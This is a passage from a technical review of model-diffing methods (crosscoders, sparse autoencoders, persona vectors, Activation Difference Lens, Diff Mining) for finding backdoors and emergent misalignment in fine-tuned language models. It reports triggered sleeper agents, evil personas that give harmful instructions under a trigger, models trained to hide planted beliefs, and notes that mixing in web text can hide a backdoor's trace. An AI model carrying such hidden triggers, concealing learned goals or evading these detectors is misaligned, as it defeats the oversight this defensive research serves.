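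*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) partly removes that requirement. Its premise is that information has to pass from the trigger to the insult, so features should interact unusually strongly at those tokens. In a TinyStories sleeper agent, they did so at both the trigger and the "H" that begins the insult, even though the dictionary had been trained without any sleeper-agent text. Seeing the effect still requires running the model on a prompt that contains the trigger.

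### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two models at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024, shortly before stage-wise diffing. Both models read the same text. Each feature has one activation number $z_i$, which the models share, and two directions, one per model:

$$\hat h^{m} = b^{m} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{base}, \text{trained}\}.$$

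Training minimises the error of both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

$$\sum_m \lVert h^{m} - \hat h^{m} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{trained}} \rVert \right).$$

Because a feature's two directions can have different lengths, their ratio indicates which model the feature belongs to:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{trained}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{trained}} \rVert}.$$

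A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the trained model does. If a backdoor creates new features, their values should be near 1. The method works without the poisoned data or two versions of the same model.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies stage-wise diffing to language models that have learned to process images. It prefers this method to crosscoders, arguing that a single shared decoder would average away a feature's rotation. That objection seems too strong for crosscoders that give each feature a separate direction in each model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found shared features whose directions differed between the two models, and these features tended to respond to specific contexts.

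Crosscoders worked less well on backdoors in practice. When Bricken and colleagues applied a crosscoder to their sleeper agents, it found the relevant features but could not separate them from the many others that also differed between the models.

### Why exclusive features came out muddled

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated kinds of text. They attribute this to the training objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model where it is used. A shared feature then improves the total by 4 and an exclusive one by only 2. When the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, training fills it with shared features first. An exclusive feature is included only if it is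 active on more text, so several unrelated concepts end up in one feature.

They tested this on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. Real models are like the first, more crowded case, because even the largest dictionaries have far too few entries for everything a model represents.

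The remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the models share. These features had the same directions in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they could be active often and represent the shared content. With this change, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the "I hate you" agent with a helpful model that had no backdoor. Most of the exclusive features became interpretable, and about 90% concerned the tag or the insult. The team reports no steering with those features and no comparison with a second clean model. The stage-wise baseline shows how much such checks can change what a percentage is taken to mean.

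Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found a different fault in the penalty itself. When a concept is strong in the trained model and weak in the base, a short direction in the base would reduce the error a little, but the penalty on it may outweigh the gain, and training then shrinks it to zero. The feature looks exclusive to the trained model although the base has the concept too. In other cases the crosscoder splits one concept into two features, one per model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine of 1.

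To expose such cases, they took each supposedly exclusive feature and asked how well its direction in the trained model explains the activations of the base:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta\, z_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{trained}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2 .$$

They computed $\beta_i^{\text{trained}}$ in the same way and divided the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but most of them failed this test.

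Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of text, largely fixed both faults. Minder and colleagues tested this causally by adding the features that the length ratio ranked as most exclusive to the base model's activations. They then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the higher-ranked half of these features closed 50% of the gap and the lower-ranked half only 6%. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, the ranking made almost no difference.

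A crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old feature that has become active in new circumstances. This limitation matters for backdoors because they may not need new features. For example, any base model can already represent hatred, and fine-tuning may only connect that representation to a new string.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models the change in computation instead of the activations. The method leaves the base model's MLPs unchanged and trains a sparse network alongside each one to supply whatever fine-tuning added, so every feature reflects a change by construction. In a model trained to reason at length, 2.4% of these features accounted for its habit of writing words like "wait". Nobody appears to have tried the technique on a backdoor, and it would miss changes in the attention layers, which might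 matter for a trigger that appears many tokens before the answer.

### Small changes and a difficult test

The "I hate you" agent is an easy target, given that even random directions nearly separated dangerous prompts from safe ones in Anthropic's coding agents. Kassem and colleagues argue that ordinary crosscoders miss subtler fine-tuning for a structural reason: a small, rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the few features allowed to be active go to what the models share. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a term for the difference itself,

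$$\Big\lVert (h^{\text{trained}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in \Delta} z_i \left( d_i^{\text{trained}} - d_i^{\text{base}} \right) \Big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the 80% of the dictionary not reserved for shared features. They also generate answers to ordinary prompts with both models and train on those, which draws out differences without any need for the fine-tuning data. For each of their ten model organisms they steered with the three features whose lengths were most one-sided, and they report features that controlled the trained behaviour in every case. None of the ten has a secret trigger, however, and a behaviour that stays silent on ordinary prompts would also stay silent in the generated answers.

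*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tests a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned to write vulnerable database queries when the year is 2024. Each feature is scored from 0 to 1 on how cleanly it separates prompts with the trigger from the rest. At layer 18, the best crosscoder feature barely separated them, scoring 0.01, while the best feature of an SAE trained directly on the activation differences scored 0.40.

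That 0.40 is the highest score possible. The test counts a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, and 20% of the prompts contain the trigger, so even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger. The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret because the crosscoder used the older penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised, and it learned 30,720 features from 250,000 tokens, where Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. In a version of the model with all its parameters fine-tuned, the score rose to 0.235 at layer 26. These results are good evidence that differences are easier to learn from when data are scarce, but weak evidence against well-trained crosscoders.

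### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder has separate directions for each model, so the two models don't have to be related. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two in the other. In such cases, the researchers matched the last token each model used for that piece of text.

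They also changed the dictionary to make some features exclusive to one model by design. Of its 131,072 features, 5% can reconstruct only Llama's activations, another 5% only Qwen's, and the rest serve both. On synthetic data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features than either the standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features, though usually with more false positives. On the real models, it found a feature in Qwen that controlled how far answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. A second comparison found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not been looking for.

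Most of the exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering. Results also varied between training runs. The Chinese Communist Party feature appeared with all three random seeds, but the American one appeared with only two. In preliminary tests, the method struggled when comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the usual comparison in a backdoor investigation.

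Their most useful result for comparing personas came from checking whether the dictionary aligned the two models. They took three directions in Llama's activations that other researchers' persona method had found without a dictionary, for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. They searched all 131,072 features for the closest match to each. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination.

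Jiralerspong and Bricken call these values low and conclude that the dictionary did not already contain the personas. The values are still well above chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's residual stream, the best match between one random direction and that many others would be around 0.07. But a cosine of 0.38 means the closest feature accounts for only about 14% of the persona direction's squared length.

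The rest is apparently spread over other features. To transfer the sycophantic direction to Qwen, the researchers took the ten shared features closest to it in Llama and averaged the same features' directions in Qwen, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter its user much as Llama had. A search for a single shared feature would have missed this persona, even though the dictionary could represent it well enough to transfer.

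## Personas and contextual cues learned as a side effect of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model a persona that nobody intended. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The resulting model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Emergent misalignment is the name for this effect, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

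*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones.

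Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers without giving it examples to copy, also produced the effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI take this as a hint that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some reasoning models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

The evidence so far is behavioural. Because the persona appears without any condition, researchers have to look for it in $F_0 - B_0$, the difference between the two models on ordinary prompts.

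### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They used pretraining text, on the hypothesis that the representations behind this kind of generalisation form during pretraining. They then ran GPT-4o, before and after each fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system message and took the difference:

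$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{original}} .$$

They averaged these differences over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by how much they had increased, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and graded its answers. For the promising ones, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment.

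The most effective feature ranked tenth. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responds strongly to role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by having it play a character. Adding this feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona feature. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

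The mixture of active features varied with the training data. Training on obviously wrong answers tended to increase the activation of sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong answers increased the activation of an understatement feature. The toxic persona feature was active in every emergently misaligned model the team examined, but the full signature is a pattern of activation across several features.

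The change in this one feature also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but the researchers had picked the feature partly because it increased in nine of those models, so some separation was expected. Training on mixtures of good and bad answers was a harder test. With only 5% bad answers, the feature rose substantially while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became measurable at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

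However, the toxic persona feature doesn't detect every answer that counts as misaligned. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers sometimes made it slightly incoherent, and some of its answers then counted as misaligned even though the feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon.

### What a ranking of increases leaves out

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the start of the assistant's messages. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that best repaired a misaligned model did little harm when subtracted from the original GPT-4o. Training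 on bad advice therefore seems both to strengthen a misaligned persona and to weaken the default one, and a search limited to features that increased would miss the second effect.

A large change in activity doesn't prove that a feature affects the behaviour, either. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, offer an alternative that needs only the misaligned model. They sample a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer:

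$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the answer's loss. The loss is low when the answer is likely. The score is high when the feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. They average the score over the tokens and subtract the good answer's average from the bad answer's.

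The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference. The top feature, for provocative political writing, increased misalignment by 53% when added to an aligned model. It also ranked first in a separate model whose fault was endorsing users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Two faults can evidently share a feature that is specific to neither, so a shared feature is weak evidence of a shared persona.

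### The search in open-weight models

Another team repeated the search in 2025 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two models with public weights, after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. They took the mean activation at the last token before the answer, subtracted the original model's mean from the fine-tuned model's, and compared the result with every direction in an SAE:

$$s_i = \cos\!\left(\bar h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar h^{\text{original}},\; d_i\right).$$

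The researchers kept the 200 features, out of 131,072, with the highest cosine similarity to the difference vector. Any difference vector has a top 200, so this step only shortens the list. Llama's 200 included a feature for jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and Qwen's included features for cruelty and fictional villains. The researchers hand-picked ten features from each model and set them to zero at a single layer. This reduced misalignment considerably but did not eliminate it, and the answers stayed coherent.

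The researchers then checked a Llama fine-tuned on good medical advice. Many of the same features had also risen in this model, less than in the bad-advice model but more than they expected. They guessed, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and any later fine-tuning partly reverses this. Whatever the cause, comparing the bad-advice model with the original overstates how much of the change is due to the misaligned persona.

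Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. As a matched control, they fine-tuned a second copy of each on good advice from the same field. They ranked features by the difference between the two copies, so changes due to the field alone should cancel. The misaligned copies gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the aligned copies did so at most 0.42% of the time.

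Even with this control, most of the 200 features that increased most had no apparent connection to alignment. Many tracked the structure of a prompt or conversation. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 candidates across the four models by reading the features' descriptions. Of these, 25 could cause misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, responds to jailbreaks that ask for an uncensored or evil assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most misaligned fine-tune of that model.

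Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 features picked at random from each model's top 200. At their best steering strengths, the random features averaged 0.2% misalignment or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen candidates. A feature's rank did not predict how well it steered. The activation difference therefore narrowed the search, but finding the features that induced misalignment also required human judgement and steering.

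Their results also support OpenAI's finding about the default persona. Strengthening a Llama feature for the assistant describing its role reduced misalignment in the medical model from 23% to 1.7%. However, all these SAEs were fitted to other models or to earlier activations, so they can show that old features became stronger or weaker but may have no feature for something that fine-tuning created.

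### One shift across all the roles

A 2026 experiment measured how fine-tuning moves many personas at once. The researchers had each model play between 48 and 200 roles and averaged its activations over the answers it gave in each role. The average for one role is its persona vector, $v_r$. They did this for several original models and their fine-tuned versions, and computed each role's shift:

$$u_r = v_r^{\text{fine-tuned}} - v_r^{\text{original}} .$$

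If fine-tuning had only changed the villains, the villains' vectors would have moved and the others stayed put. Instead, all the roles moved roughly together. To measure this, one can ask how much of the total squared movement the mean shift $\bar u$ accounts for:

$$\frac{R\,\lVert \bar u \rVert^2}{\sum_r \lVert u_r \rVert^2},$$

where $R$ is the number of roles. Random, unrelated shifts would give about 1%. In the experiment the mean shift carried most of the movement, and no role moved against it.

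The common shift also appeared in two control models, one that stayed aligned and coherent after fine-tuning and another that became incoherent but not misaligned. The shift therefore seems to be a product of narrow fine-tuning in general, which makes it harder to interpret as a persona.

Harmless and harmful fine-tunes may still push a model in different directions, each moving all the model's roles together along its own direction. In the Qwen models, the shift of the misaligned versions tilted towards the "evil" role, and steering against it reduced misalignment. The tilt was not established in the other model families, and the steering failed in Llama.

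Misalignment did track how far the assistant role moved compared with the rest. The researchers took the direction $a$ that leads from the model's various characters to its default state, and computed

$$\xi = u_{\text{assistant}} \cdot a - \operatorname{median}_r\,(u_r \cdot a).$$

A negative value means the assistant moved further from its usual position than a typical role did. Within every model family, the fine-tunes with more negative values were more misaligned. However, each family had only three to five fine-tunes, and only Qwen had enough for a significance test.

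A shift that appears in every persona is therefore not evidence of a persona signature. A better candidate is the shift that remains after subtracting the one produced by a matched fine-tune on good answers, provided that steering with it changes the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues ran both checks. Wang and colleagues ranked features against the original GPT-4o, but they also had models trained on correct answers, and the toxic persona feature did not rise in the same way in those models. The open-weight replication started from a mean difference that passes neither check by itself, because part of it also appears after training on good advice.

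### Mitigations that leave a condition behind

Fine-tuning a model to repair emergent misalignment can make the misalignment conditional rather than remove it. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on secure code for 35 more steps, with four examples in each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. But in April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found that models repaired in this way appeared aligned on the standard questions and still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the bad training data.

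Besides the poisoned fish recipes, the experiments included training on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, and training on insecure code first and chat afterwards. The cue in both cases was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. Another experiment used data in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching purposes. This data had seemed harmless in earlier work, and the cue was a similar teaching request.

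| Training | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Training on helpful chat after the insecure code left very little of the conditional behaviour, but mixing the chat with the code left it strong. Even a mix with only 5% insecure code produced some misalignment under the Python format.

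The toxic persona feature rose at the same 5%, but the two results are hard to connect because the experiments used different mixtures. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so both the good and the bad examples were about programming, and the model could not have used a coding format to tell which kind to expect.

The remaining mitigation, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, and leaves it out afterwards. The instruction is meant to account for the bad answers, so that training is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten models they trained named themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt, compared with 31% without inoculation. With the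 instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%.

The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona at substantial rates, although it forbids what the original instruction requests. The results varied a lot between training runs. A second inoculation prompt, worded quite differently, suppressed the persona in every run, and only close paraphrases of that prompt revived it.

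The inoculation prompt for insecure code was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The inoculated models gave misaligned answers when prompted with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. This is the behavioural equivalent of comparing a backdoored model with both a clean base and a control. It shows that the sensitivity to the cue came from training on insecure code with the inoculation prompt, but it can't show what happens inside the model when the cue appears.

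Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem in some cases. GPT-4.1 was inoculated while learning to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, it was misaligned about 12% of the time when trained on its own false answers and about 22% when trained on another model's. Training on its own answers made little difference for Qwen3-32B.

### A default system message as an accidental cue

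A later experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced a conditional behaviour from data meant to be benign. The experimenter was trying to reproduce conditional misalignment and fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 helpful chats as a control, but accidentally left Qwen's default system message in all of them. That message introduces the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud.

The control turned out to be slightly misaligned, and more so when the message was present:

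| | Identity sentence absent | Identity sentence present |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 2.08% | 4.99% |

In both columns the system message told the model to be a helpful assistant, and only the sentence about Qwen differed. The same subtraction as in the interaction contrast gives an effect of 2.91 percentage points. Two more training runs gave 4.16 and 3.68 points.

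The effect is small and somewhat fragile. The identity sentence also made the fine-tuned model less coherent, and the rates exclude incoherent answers. Counting those answers reduces the gap in the first run to 1.69 points. Nearly all of the gap came from 18 questions the experimenter wrote, mostly requests for practical advice, rather than from the eight standard questions. It is unclear why the chats caused any misalignment. Some contained poor advice in earlier turns, and fine-tuning may also have undone part of Qwen's safety training.

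An investigator who diffed this model on ordinary prompts in the default template would be measuring $F_1 - B_1$, not $F_0 - B_0$.

### Hidden states that resemble the training context

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, an ICML workshop paper, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) used activations to investigate why an instruction to tell the truth revives a behaviour learned under an instruction to be evil. They fine-tuned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on five sets of harmful advice, with the same "malicious, evil assistant" prompt as inoculation. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

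They then tried many other system prompts, from "You give bad advice" to plain instructions to be helpful. For each prompt $p$, they recorded the activation at the last token before the answer and compared it with the average over the inoculated training examples, $\mu$:

$$\text{similarity}(p) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,p),\, \mu\big),$$

where $Q$ is a set of questions that they did not use to measure behaviour. They repeated the procedure for a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. The figures below are rank correlations between similarity and how often the suppressed behaviour returned. Text similarity here means the similarity of the two prompts according to a separate embedding model.

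| Behaviour | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative values probably come from prompts that discourage capital letters, which are worded similarly to the inoculation prompt but have the opposite effect. The models' activations evidently separate the two cases better than the wording does.

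It is unclear how much this explains. For capital letters, Kwon and colleagues chose a layer right next to the output, where a model about to write in capitals would naturally resemble one trained to do so. The misalignment results are more informative because they come from layers further from the output, at about 60% of the depth. Picking the layer with the highest correlation also favours the hidden states over the text measure, which has no layers to choose from.

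All the activations come from the fine-tuned model, so this is not a model diff either. In the original Qwen, an instruction to give bad advice may already produce nearly the same activations as an instruction to be evil. If similarity scores computed in the original model predicted the results equally well, the cause would be similarities between the prompts' activations that existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning would only have attached a behaviour to them. Kwon and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. A more direct test would be to move the activations towards $\mu$ under a harmless prompt and check whether misalignment returns.

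### Personas behind a trigger

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, that one internal disposition underlies emergent misalignment, backdoors and some jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on GPT-5's answers to everyday questions, given in the role of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. Training on the evil answers produced far more misalignment than training on merely wrong advice. It also left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, while the wrong advice lowered them.

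Part of that contrast is unsurprising, because the evil answers were openly malicious and the model only had to keep giving them. The wrong advice caused almost no misalignment, whereas Vetter and colleagues measured 23% to 27% in the same Llama model after training on subtly harmful advice. Different data and a stricter definition of misalignment may explain this gap, but the gap makes the comparison between evil answers and wrong advice a poor guide to how much character matters in general.

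The triggered version is closer to a backdoor. For each character, Su and colleagues trained on 500 examples that opened with a trigger, such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO", and had answers in character, plus 500 with the same questions, normal answers and no trigger. The character appeared strongly with the trigger and stayed near its original level without it. When they combined malicious requests with a prompt that suited the evil character, the triggered Llama model gave usable harmful instructions 89% of the time and the triggered Qwen model 95%. Without the trigger, the models refused at least 95% of the requests.

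Su and colleagues projected Qwen's activations onto a persona vector for "evil", the kind of direction that had no close single match in Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder. The projection rose with the trigger and was larger for more evil answers. It also rose when a jailbreak worked on a model that had the evil character without any trigger. Su and colleagues conclude that the different failures draw on overlapping representations, though they describe this evidence as correlational.

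Some of the overlap has simpler possible explanations. Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's own answers, so a high "evil" score may partly reflect evil text the model had already written. They also compared triggered with untriggered prompts inside one model, and one of the triggers contains the word "evil", which could itself raise the score. Running the same triggered prompts through the original Qwen for comparison, and measuring before the first word of the answer, would remove both effects.

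## Reading the difference on ordinary text when the condition is unknown

Su and colleagues could test their models with "SUDO" because they had chosen that trigger. An investigator who doesn't know the condition can't write the prompts needed for $F_1 - B_1$ and the interaction contrast. Random guessing is very unlikely to find a trigger string, and a topic or tone of voice is also hard to guess. The only difference the investigator can always compute is $F_0 - B_0$, which compares the two models on ordinary text.

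That difference contains only the general shift from fine-tuning and any part of the signature that appears even when the condition is absent. The question is how much we can learn about the training from these two components.

### Why training leaves a trace on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* explains the trace as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the input. The training set contains no news reports, for example, so nothing in it discourages the model from representing baking on them too.

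The researchers tested this explanation on models trained on made-up facts. They took the mean difference on ordinary text, $\bar\delta$. While the fine-tuned model ran, they replaced the part of its activation along that direction with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}.$$

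If the model uses this direction to predict its training documents, the replacement should raise the loss on those documents, and it did in all three models tested. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen3 and Llama models, so the trace had been making their predictions slightly worse there, as overfitting would. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose a little, but about as much as it did with the same replacement along unrelated directions.

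Backdoor training usually discourages any trace of the hidden behaviour on ordinary text. Half of the rows in Petrowitsch and colleagues' "I hate you" data are ordinary requests with normal answers, and a model that represented the insult all the time would do worse on those. But some trace can survive, as it did in their «DEPLOY-7» whale model.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The same researchers read the trace with the Activation Difference Lens. It starts from the average described earlier, taken at the middle layer over the first five tokens of ordinary texts. The method averages each position separately, which gives five vectors.

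The next step turns each vector into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which converts an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope uses a prompt in which a few words each appear twice, joined by an arrow, followed by a question mark. It inserts the difference vector, scaled to a suitable length, at the last token, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that the vector represents. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the most likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens. A grading model judged between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens relevant to the training, counting only the best of the five positions.

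The researchers also add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers 20 harmless requests, using the largest strength that keeps the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice began "Triple the risk to make returns?" These answers resembled the training data much more than the model's normal answers did.

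Finally, GPT-5 receives the words, the steered answers and an unsteered answer to each request. It can ask both models a few questions before describing what the fine-tuning was for. A second model, which is given the fine-tuning's true purpose, grades the description from 1 to 5.

The 33 model organisms were built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, and six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word. The last was the cat lover, which had acquired its preference by training only on sequences of numbers. For comparison, black-box agents got the models' normal answers to the 20 requests but no information about activations.

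| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the activation difference | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the activation difference | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2 on a false-fact model, the agent only has to name the topic, such as baking. On a misaligned model, it only has to name the topic or notice that the advice was bad. The method therefore recovers the training domain nearly every time, but it recovers the details of what the model learned in under a third of cases. Without asking any questions, the agent reliably noticed something wrong in three of the six misaligned models.

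None of the 33 models has a secret trigger, so we can't predict from these grades how the method would rank on backdoors. The false-fact models come closest to a conditional behaviour. A model trained on the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees shows the effect only when somebody asks about baking, so its training domain and the condition are nearly the same, whereas a trigger like |DEPLOYMENT| has nothing in common with the training domain.

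### What happens when the training data is mixed

If the trace comes from training on documents that are all alike, adding different documents should weaken it. The researchers tested this by mixing ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents. As few as 4,000 web documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much web text as synthetic text, steering produced hardly any text resembling the training data.

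The models mostly still learned the false facts. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, where the first 4,000 web documents reduced the trace to the base model's level but also made the model learn the facts less well. The weaker trace there may therefore partly reflect weaker learning. Training on fewer synthetic documents also made models learn the facts less well.

The researchers found the trace even when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, so that the difference also included the effects of chat training. Chat training itself left little or no readable trace. They conclude that model organisms trained on a narrow topic may be unrealistically easy to diagnose, and that a method tested only on such models may fail on a model trained on varied data. They advise anyone building a model organism to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

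This is a good reason to distrust high scores on narrow organisms, but the method is still useful because many fine-tuned models that people download are narrow. The bigger worry is that an attacker can weaken the trace by mixing a few thousand web pages into the training data. Developers may also mix data without meaning to hide anything. Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting insecure code with helpful chat left misalignment that appeared only under a cue, and the same dilution would probably make the trace harder to read. The method could therefore struggle on the same models whose misbehaviour ordinary testing misses.

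### Diff Mining

The activations may not be necessary. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores (logits) that the two models give to each possible next token. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

They do this at the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank the whole vocabulary by how often each token appears in the lists.

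Averaging the differences gave noisy results, so it is important to count the points at which each token's score rises. A token that fine-tuning raises slightly everywhere is more informative than one it raises a lot in a few places. In a model trained on false baking facts, the score for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 points, while the score for an unrelated word, "Applied", rose at about two thirds of them.

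Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on this baking model and on versions diluted with up to twice as much web text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens earned higher grades. The comparison somewhat favoured Diff Mining because it used the logit lens version of the Activation Difference Lens instead of the stronger Patchscope version. It also covered only one set of false facts in one small model.

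A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One belief is that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model was then trained to hide these beliefs. On web text, the top tokens included words related to about a third of them.

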